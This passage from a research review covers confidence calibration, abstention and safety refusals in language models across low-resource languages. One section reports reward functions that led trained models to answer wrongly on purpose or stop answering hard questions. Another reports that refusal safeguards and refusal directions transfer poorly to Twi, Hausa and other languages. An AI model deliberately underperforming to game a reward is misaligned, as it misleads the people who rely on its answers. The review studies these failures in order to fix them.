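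According to these formulas, however, the test can never change the decision, which always matches the vote with feedback. Suppose most judgements without feedback are "true" and most judgements with feedback in some language are "false". The two sets are on opposite sides of an even split, so they are further from each other than the judgements without feedback are from an even split. The feedback effect is then larger, and the vote with feedback decides. If no language's majority differs from the majority without feedback, both votes give the same result.

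Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that using this vote alone lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Random variation, or a software detail that the formulas omit, could explain the difference. Ignoring feedback altogether lowered scores by 3.1 to 6.9 points, so feedback was more clearly useful.

The table shows abstention accuracy in four low-resource languages, on exam questions and on commonsense questions.

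| Abstention accuracy (%) | Aya, exam | Aya, commonsense | ChatGPT, exam | ChatGPT, commonsense | GPT-4o, exam | GPT-4o, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 50.7 | 50.3 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 56.1 | 55.6 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| CausalAbstain | 56.1 | 63.2 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 68.7 | 71.6 |

With ChatGPT, asking for a confidence number scored highest of the three methods, but this may be an artefact of the measure. On exam questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence scored only 22.9% in better-resourced languages and 45.6% in low-resource ones. ChatGPT's score also rose, from 44.7% to 59.6%. A system that abstained on nearly everything would produce this pattern, because its score would rise with its error rate. Reporting coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective error (the error rate on those answers) would show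 whether this explains the scores.

### Agreement between answers in different languages

A model that gives the same answer in several languages may be more likely to be right. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) uses this idea to decide when to abstain. A separate translation model translates the question and its options into six other languages. The main model answers each version, and the translation model translates the answers back into the original language. The system then selects the answer most similar to the rest. The confidence score is the average similarity between that answer and the others, with extra weight for near-identical ones. If the score is below a cut-off, the system abstains. Each question takes six calls to the main model and up to twelve rounds of translation.

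Duwal tested five models on 200 exam questions per language and scored them with

score = abstention accuracy × coverage

| Language | Best score without the method | Best score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% |

Duwal suggests that poor translation explains the loss in Yoruba. On a standard measure of quality, the translation model scored 26.6 when translating from Yoruba into English and 48.1 from Swahili.

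The gains are less certain than they look. In Bengali, all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of their answers probably failed the automatic marking because of their format, so the method may have corrected the format as well as the content. Duwal also used the test results to choose the cut-offs, and the right-hand column shows the best of 15 combinations of model and language group.

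The score can also reward withholding answers at random more than withholding exactly the wrong ones. A model that gets 24.5% of its answers right can raise its score to 27.9% by withholding a random 26% of its answers. Withholding exactly the wrong answers would not raise its score, because its abstention accuracy would be 100% but its coverage would fall to 24.5%.

Agreement across languages is strong evidence of a correct answer only if the errors in each language are independent. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right 60% of the time in each of three languages, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and all three are the same wrong answer 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.133³). A unanimous answer is then right 97% of the time. If the model draws on the same knowledge in all three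 languages and always gives the same answer, a unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time.

Real models are somewhere in between, but gaps shared across languages are common. Aijaz and colleagues found that models lack most facts about Arab culture whether the question is in Arabic or English. A model may fill such a gap with the same plausible guess in every language, and the agreement would raise confidence in a wrong answer. A translation error can have the same effect. If the translation model mistranslates a Swahili symptom the same way each time, the main model may give six matching answers about the wrong symptom.

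### Reasoning in English

Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, tested a method that needs no translation and no second call to the model. They left multiple-choice questions in their original language, told the models to reason in English, and compared nine ways of measuring confidence across 22 languages. These measures worked much better in low-resource languages when the models reasoned in English, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed.

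They conclude that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages, and that the bottleneck is writing text in those languages. Methods based on token probabilities gave the best measure of confidence in smaller models, while verbalised confidence worked best in larger ones. This is encouraging for services that use large commercial models without access to token probabilities. It is also consistent with the poor results for verbalised confidence in Aya and in the small and medium-sized models that Grimbly tested.

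Alfarano and colleagues also give guidance on choosing abstention thresholds in multilingual settings. Changing the reasoning language can change a model's confidence, so a developer who switches to English reasoning should choose the threshold again, using answers the model reached by reasoning in English.

### When the model can't read the question

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* suggests that comprehension is the main bottleneck. Qwen3-4B reasoned mostly in English whatever the language of the question, but it solved only 29.3% of a set of school mathematics problems in Swahili, compared with 96.5% in English. Starting its reasoning with a correct English translation of the problem raised Swahili accuracy to 88.0%, while taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply raised it only to 31.7%.

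These results don't directly contradict Alfarano and colleagues, who measured how well confidence predicts errors. Reasoning in English could make confidence a better predictor of errors without improving comprehension, for example if a model that has misread a question becomes less sure of its answer. Grimbly's translation test, in which accuracy and AUROC both improved, also suggests that poor comprehension is part of the problem. Model ability may matter too, since the comprehension gap was smaller in gpt-oss-20b than in Qwen3-4B.

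A model's English reasoning can also contain doubts that the user never sees. In an example from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), a model's reasoning trace shows uncertainty about the Swahili wording of a problem about kittens. The model then calculates 3 × 12 instead of 3 × 7 and states the solution confidently in its final reply.

Software can use such signs to decide which questions to translate. The researchers who tested Qwen3-4B counted a question as misread if the model got it wrong on its own but right with the English translation. They compared several detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of misread questions a detector flags and the share of understood questions it does not flag.

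| Detector | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from each language's usual rate of misreading | 66.2% | 53.4% |
| Asking the model whether it understood | 61.6% | 50.7% |
| Average token probability of the reasoning | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Probe on the last hidden state of the reasoning | 85.5% | 75.4% |

Asking the model whether it understood worked less well than guessing from the language alone. The probe was much better, and it also outperformed token probability in three languages absent from its training data, including Wolof, a West African language.

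When the probe detected a misreading, GPT-4.1 translated the question and the model started again. Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 81.1% to 88.0% with only 19% of the questions translated. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. The gain was smaller on science and technology questions, where accuracy rose from 72.7% to 74.3%, and full translation gave 76.5%.

The saving comes mainly from the better-resourced languages. In Swahili, the system translated 86% of the mathematics problems, so a Swahili service might as well translate everything and skip the probe. It would also need a translator that translates from Swahili well, since translation raised coverage more than accuracy in Yao and colleagues' tests.

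### Choosing the language case by case

In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) argue against using any one language for every question. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B the same questions in the original language, in English, or in both, and also tested two ways of switching between languages.

**RouteGate** first prompts the model with the question in its original language. If the model's confidence is low, or its better-calibrated layers strongly favour a different answer, RouteGate prompts it again with the question in both languages. This takes one or two calls but requires access to the model's layers.

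**SeqGate** uses one long prompt, in which the model reasons in the original language, then in English, and then reconciles the results. To limit the cost, it does this only for groups of languages with a high risk index:

risk index = share of questions wrong in every mode × worst ECE of any layer × (1 − entropy / maximum entropy)

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, so the index is high where the model is often wrong, poorly calibrated and confident.

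The table shows accuracy in the low-resource group, which contains only Urdu and Yoruba, with ECE in brackets. Both are in percent.

| Method | Llama, reading | Qwen, reading | Llama, exam | Qwen, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 44.6 (12.4) | 46.0 (9.4) | 23.5 (10.0) | 28.6 (12.8) |
| English | 44.3 (12.8) | 85.4 (6.5) | 29.4 (13.1) | 35.9 (18.2) |
| Both | 44.3 (14.1) | 81.7 (9.3) | 33.7 (13.5) | 44.6 (17.6) |
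| RouteGate | 55.2 (7.7) | 71.1 (13.2) | 28.6 (4.0) | 38.0 (10.7) |
| SeqGate | 69.7 (11.3) | 83.6 (8.4) | 34.1 (9.2) | 51.4 (13.5) |

No method is best on every task and measure. On reading comprehension, Qwen had higher accuracy and lower ECE with everything in English than with either switching method. Adding the original text to the English lowered accuracy, an effect Mitra and Agrawal call bilingual interference. On the exam questions, Qwen did better with both languages than with English alone. SeqGate gave the highest accuracy there, but its confidence was less well calibrated than RouteGate's.

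The switching methods can also lower accuracy. In the middle group of languages, which includes Swahili, SeqGate lowered Qwen's reading accuracy from 66.3% to 63.0%, while using English alone raised it to 86.6%. A developer would have to test each mode in each language to detect this.

Llama's reading accuracy with the English versions was 81.8% in the high-resource group and 44.3% in the low-resource group. This gap is hard to explain, because the English versions came from the benchmark and should be nearly identical whichever language a question is paired with. Some of the large gains from switching may therefore reflect a problem with the test. Mitra and Agrawal also exclude the cost of translation, and a working service would have to use less accurate translations than the benchmark's.

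### When the knowledge is local

Reasoning in English can't give a model a fact it never learned, and the model may fail to retrieve one it learned in another language. *MultiNRC* (2025) reports that translating questions into English helped with mathematics but, on average, made a negligible difference on questions that depend on cultural knowledge.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, took facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages and asked about each fact in the other languages. Compared with answering directly, reasoning in English raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and having the model first consider where the fact came from and then choose a language to reason in, such as Japanese for a question about a small Japanese town, raised it by 15. The second method still takes a single call, and it did slightly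 better than telling the model which language the article was in (53.1% against 51.0%).

Repeating the process 13 times and combining the answers raised the gain to about 21 points. When the model instead reasoned once in each of a fixed set of languages, accuracy would have risen by 44 points if software could always pick a correct answer when there was one. Some of those correct answers would be lucky guesses, but the gap shows that selecting an answer is a large part of the difficulty. A majority vote can discard a local fact that the model retrieves in only one or two languages. On these facts, a selection method that also considered minority answers gained 16.0 points, compared with 15.3 for a majority vote.

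Reasoning in several languages also made a model's answers agree more often when the same question was asked in different languages. On facts with articles in every language tested, agreement rose by up to 6 points more than the gain in accuracy could explain. Because two right answers nearly always agree and a right answer hardly ever agrees with a wrong one, most of this extra agreement must come from pairs of wrong answers. A service that combined this method with an agreement check like Duwal's could therefore accept more wrong answers. Diskind and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether a model's confidence is lower when it chooses an unhelpful language or lacks the fact in all of them.

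## Can a model be trained to admit ignorance, and does the training carry over to other languages?

Methods applied when a model answers a question depend on the signs of doubt it already gives. Training can change those signs, for example by rewarding the model for stating low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The main studies of such training used English questions, so its effect in Swahili or Yoruba depends on how well the learned behavior carries over from English.

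### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They trace such guesses to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text, but it can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They show that the model's error rate on these facts after this stage should be at least the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They do not compare languages, but more facts probably appear only once in a language with little text.

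The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has a probability p of being right, then

average score for guessing = p

average score for "I don't know" = 0

Guessing is therefore better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gives partial credit at best. A developer who tunes a model to do well on these benchmarks will tend to produce one that guesses.

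Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the test's instructions and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 0.9, for example, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1 point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain 0.5.

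The choice of scoring matters most where accuracy is low. The models in Grimbly's study got 69% of questions right in English and 35% in African languages. On 100 questions in each, ordinary scoring would give them 69 and 35 points, because it doesn't count the harm of wrong answers. If they also lost 1 point per error, they would score 38 in English and −30 in the African languages, where they would do better to answer nothing and score 0.

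Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know an answer, according to tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026. A strong model therefore does not have to guess often. But how often a model guesses may vary by language, since Aijaz and colleagues found that models hedged more in Arabic than in English about facts they did not know.

### Paying for honest confidence

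Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers, scores each one, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the score so that it also depends on the confidence the model states. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

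reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. The table shows a model's score at different confidence values when its best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

The honest value earns the most, and a confident bluff loses 0.4 on average. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, all four would earn 0.3.

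This holds for any probability p of being right. Averaging the reward over right and wrong outcomes and simplifying gives

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

Whatever answer the model chooses, the second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, so the model earns the most reward by reporting p. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by giving a worse answer to improve its calibration. Damani and colleagues prove the same for other bounded penalties that favor honest confidence, as long as the reward for a right answer is large enough.

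A model trained with RLCR still answers when it doesn't know, but gives a low confidence score. The training does not teach it to stay silent, because a guess with an honest confidence score never earns less than zero reward on average. The software around the model must decide whether to pass the answer on.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 English questions about short passages. They had removed some of the relevant passages, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In a second experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and on five other sets.

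| Training | Accuracy, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (passages test) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Passages, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Passages, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
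| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR training reduced accuracy on familiar questions almost not at all, and it made the model's stated confidence far more useful. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, stated confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

In RLCR, the model also writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it states its confidence. RLCR's reward mattered more than this analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on unfamiliar questions rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

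### Rewards that teach a model to fail

If the reward leaves out the term for correctness, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that reports its confidence honestly scores −0.21 on average for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

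If the reward keeps the term for correctness but doubles the Brier penalty, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model gains by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy on questions with missing passages from 63% to 53% for easy questions, from 43% to 23% for medium ones and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on the other two. With the original RLCR reward, accuracy on the questions with missing passages stayed within 1 percentage point of the right-or-wrong level.

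This would be a particular danger if a developer added questions in low-resource languages to the training. The model would have less than a 0.5 chance of answering many of them correctly, so a badly chosen reward could teach it to stop answering in those languages.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is like agreeing to answer at every target below 0.7 and to stay silent at every target above it. One can therefore build a reward by adding up the scores over all targets, with a weight w(t) for each:

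reward if right = ∫₀^q w(t) dt

reward if wrong = −∫₀^q w(t) · t / (1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these come to 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is the RLCR reward. With other weights, honesty is still the best policy, but the reward punishes overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence. In most of the tests, the trained models leaned in the expected direction. A health service might prefer a model that leans towards underconfidence, but the reward furthest in that direction gave much lower accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, 33% compared with 53% on the easy ones, although in theory it offered no gain from wrong answers.

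### Confidence that stays on a few values

Calibration rewards can also fail because a model rarely states low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

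RLCR can reward only the values that a model actually states. If the model states value i with probability πᵢ, and that value earns uᵢ on average, the push that training gives it is

push on value i = πᵢ · (uᵢ − average reward over all values)

A model that hardly ever admits doubt learns to do so very slowly. For example, a model might have a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and state its confidence as either 0.9 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push from training towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If it states each value half the time, the push is 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

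When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The confidence the model usually stated moved closer to its average accuracy, but it got no better at telling which answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, from 0.54 to 0.69 on familiar questions. They started from an earlier Qwen model without instruction or reasoning training, which may explain the difference.

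The proposed fix, CalibSFT, gives the model examples of the full range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns to state low confidence in its wrong answers without learning to imitate their reasoning. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods tested.

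The clustering may be worse in low-resource languages. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Aya stated the same confidence number for almost every question in those languages. A calibration reward would then have very little variation to reinforce, even if the training questions were in those languages.

### No guarantee in a new language

The proof that honesty earns the most reward covers only questions for which the model receives a reward. On other questions, the model's confidence depends on what it happened to learn from the training set, where several behaviors can earn the same reward.

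Suppose one model lowers its confidence when a question is about an obscure subject, and another when it has trouble recalling the answer. Both could be perfectly calibrated in English, with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 80%. If accuracy falls to 50% on the same questions in Swahili, the first model will still report 80% on average, because the subjects are just as obscure, and its ECE will be at least 0.3. The second model might lower its confidence because recall is harder in Swahili. Training in English gives no reason to favor either method. Refusals taught in English raise a similar problem, covered in the next section.

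Much of the benefit of training can be lost on unfamiliar tasks, even within English. After training on the passages, the RLCR model ranked its answers about as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones (AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69), but its ECE was seven times higher. It could also state high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. If the same pattern held across languages, a developer could correct the confidence values with some labelled questions in each language. But ranking also got worse after the mathematics training, and a probe trained in French ranked Qwen3's answers much less well in Japanese.

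Training in the target language would avoid the problem, but it requires many questions with answers that software can check. Damani and colleagues used 15,000 to 20,000, while AfriMMLU has 500 per language. Machine translation could supply more, but as earlier sections showed, translated questions can be easier for a model than questions people write themselves.

### Self-knowledge trained in English

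Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested transfer between languages directly. Their method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), puts two separate prompts to a model for each question. One asks for the answer, and the other asks whether the model knows the answer, yes or no. The reward combines the two replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
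|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

When the researchers rewarded only agreement between the two replies, the model learned to say "I don't know" to every question. It stopped doing this when they reduced the size of the training steps.

ESMA makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and scores every copy on both prompts. It then moves the original model towards the changes that scored best, and repeats. This lets one score cover a copy's behaviour in two separate conversations.

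The main measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), compares how often a model claims to know an answer it gets right with how often it claims to know one it gets wrong:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers claimed as known) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers claimed as known)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the claims contain no information, and Park and colleagues describe 1 as moderate. If a model is usually right, saying yes to everything would make most of its claims true, but it would not raise d′.

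After training on English trivia, Qwen2.5-1.5B's d′ on similar questions rose from 0.20 to 0.93, about the same as for OpenAI's GPT 5.2 (0.94). Before training, the model claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the first figure was unchanged and the second had fallen to 23%.

The improvement also extended to newly learned facts. The researchers taught the model about invented events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so it was not just recognising famous subjects.

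They then tested the same model, without further training, in Chinese, Korean and Spanish on MKQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The last column of the table is recalculated from the study's other results.

| Language | Accuracy, before → after | d′, before → after | Wrong answers claimed as known, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (trivia) | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 | 50% → 23% |
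| Chinese | 6.8% → 5.9% | 0.08 → 0.29 | 93% → 97% |
| Korean | 2.8% → 2.0% | 0.27 → 0.42 | 25% → 36% |
| Spanish | 10.0% → 8.2% | 0.49 → 0.63 | 84% → 65% |

Self-knowledge improved in all three languages, which would be unlikely if the model had learned only how to respond to English wording. But d′ rose by only 0.14 to 0.21, compared with 0.73 in English. Different questions may explain part of this gap, since the gain ranged from 0.27 to 0.82 on three other English question sets.

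In Chinese, the model got 94% of the questions wrong and still claimed to know nearly all the answers. After the training, it falsely claimed to know answers more often in both Chinese and Korean. Its claims had become slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it also claimed to know the answer more often, and d′ is designed to exclude that tendency. A developer would have to measure the rate of false claims in each language as well as d′.

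The test covers one small model with very low accuracy, so the Korean figures in particular rest on few correct answers. All three languages also have plenty of digital text. The experiment therefore does not show whether the improvement would carry over to a language such as Hausa, where the model might not understand the question about its own knowledge.

### Tuning in one language, overconfidence in another

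The evidence from low-resource languages comes from a different kind of training, in following instructions. Huang and colleagues, whose finding on overconfidence appeared earlier, trained three open models on instruction data in high-resource languages, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages, including Yoruba, Amharic and Swahili. They measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave each option, which software could read, rather than from what the models said about their knowledge.

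They also tested **label smoothing**, which changes what the model learns from each example. Normally, the training target gives a probability of 1 to the correct next token and 0 to all others, so the model always gains by becoming more certain. With K possible tokens and a smoothing rate β, the target becomes

target for the correct token = 1 − β + β / K

target for each other token = β / K

If there were only four tokens and β were 0.1, the target would be 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the others. A model that gave the correct token a probability above 0.925 would be penalised for being too certain.

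The table shows results for two of the models after tuning on one instruction dataset, OpenHermes, either without smoothing or with a smoothing rate of 0.1. All figures are percentages.

| Model and language | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, before | ECE, tuned | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Yoruba | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 6.5 |
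| Gemma 2, Amharic | 26.8 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 2, Swahili | 32.3 | 35.6 | 34.9 | 4.5 | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2, all 42 languages | 32.6 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1, Yoruba | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Amharic | 29.2 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, Swahili | 35.6 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1, all 42 languages | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

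Ordinary tuning made Gemma 2, the smallest model, far too confident in languages where it barely beat guessing. Smoothing removed nearly all of the added calibration error, without any training examples in those languages. Llama 3.1 had much less of this error to remove, and smoothing made its calibration slightly worse in Yoruba.

The effect of smoothing also depends on the tuning data. When the researchers tuned Mistral-7B on another dataset, Alpaca, smoothing raised its ECE in Amharic from 14.4% to 20.4% at a rate of 0.1 and to 32.1% at 0.2. On a harder test with up to ten options, smoothing lowered Llama 3.1's average ECE only from 15.9% to 15.3% after tuning on OpenHermes. A developer can't assume that a rate chosen in English will help in every language.

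Smoothing also works partly by making a model less certain about everything. In Yoruba, it raised the tuned Gemma 2's entropy from 1.30 to 1.84 bits. The maximum with four options is 2 bits, so the smoothed model treated them as almost equally likely. That suits a model with 29% accuracy, but LLaMA3 was also well calibrated in Yoruba when its answers were guesses. Huang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unknown whether smoothing helps to identify which Yoruba answers are right.

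The label smoothing results thus show that training in one group of languages can prevent overconfidence in another, and the ESMA results show that some ability to recognise errors can carry over between well-resourced languages. Testing whether that ability carries over to a low-resource language would take three copies of one model: one trained with RLCR in English, one with RLCR in Swahili, and one in English with a right-or-wrong reward. All three would then answer the same questions in both languages. If the English RLCR copy ranked its Swahili answers as well as the Swahili RLCR copy did, English training would be enough to teach the model which answers are likely to be wrong. If it did no better than the copy trained with the right-or-wrong reward, developers would need training questions in Swahili.

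## Does safety training in English carry over to low-resource languages?

Refusing a harmful request is similar to abstaining from a question the model would probably get wrong. Both are trained behaviours, and both require the model to recognise when they apply. There is more research on how refusal carries over between languages than on how abstention does, so refusal offers some evidence on whether a behaviour trained mostly in English also works in Hausa or Twi.

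Refusing harmful requests is only partly comparable to signalling ignorance. A harmful request is harmful in any language, so a model should refuse it in all of them. But a model may know a fact in English and not in Swahili, so it should sometimes answer in one language and abstain in the other. Harm is also usually apparent from the request, while ignorance depends on what the model has learned. A model could reliably refuse harmful requests in Swahili and still confidently state a wrong dose, or it could express doubt well and fail to refuse harmful requests.

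### Refusals in ten languages

Government AI institutes from several countries tested language models' refusals in a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) published a first summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

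*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The participating institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language judged whether the replies were safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were somewhat weaker in most other languages than in English, but the results for every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

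The exercise also compared human judgements with those of a language model used as an automatic judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. On one set of 400 Japanese replies, people counted 152 refusals (38%) and the automatic judge only 67 (17%). In Swahili, the judge missed a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...").

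Politeness may make refusals harder to count. The institutes found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no". Most of the studies below also use automatic judges, so some of the differences they report between languages may be counting errors.

### A refusal signal inside the model

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) avoids automatic judges by measuring refusal inside the model for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers of each language corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them in a form people in the region would naturally use, giving a literal and a localised version of each prompt.

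The researchers took the model's average hidden state for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

r_English = average(harmful English prompts) − average(harmless English prompts)

This difference is the English refusal direction. They calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of it lay along the English direction:

share retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

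A share of 100% means harmful prompts in the language move the hidden state as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A negative share means they move it the opposite way. The table shows the results at layer 16, in percent.

| Language | Mistral, literal | Mistral, localised | Llama, literal | Llama, localised | Qwen2.5, literal | Qwen2.5, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
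| Twi | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −2.9 | −1.6 | −3.7 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | 1.9 | −7.4 | −7.6 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | −7.7 | 27.3 | 27.7 | −1.1 | −2.3 |

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English signal remained. The exception was Llama in Swahili. Native speakers who read the models' replies also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Localising the prompts changed the remaining share by at most 3.2 percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural references can't explain most of the loss.

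Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the meaning of the prompts but do not connect it to refusal. Their evidence is that the literal and localised versions produced nearly the same direction within each language (cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical). But this compares two wordings in the same language, so it does not test whether the direction matches the one in English. Both calculations also subtract the same harmless prompts, so any general difference between the harmful and harmless sets, such as their topics, would raise the similarity.

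The models may have understood some prompts poorly. Native speakers rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages, although it gave one fluent Swahili reply to a request that it clearly understood and should have refused. The models also split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the hidden states. The study covered only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not test whether changing the signal would change the replies.

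### Do languages share a refusal direction?

Earlier work had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel. They then added the English direction to the model's hidden states as it processed harmful requests:

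h′ = h + α · r_English

Here α sets the strength of the push. In Gemma 2, harmful answers fell to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba they fell only from 58% to 28%.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the tests in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik.

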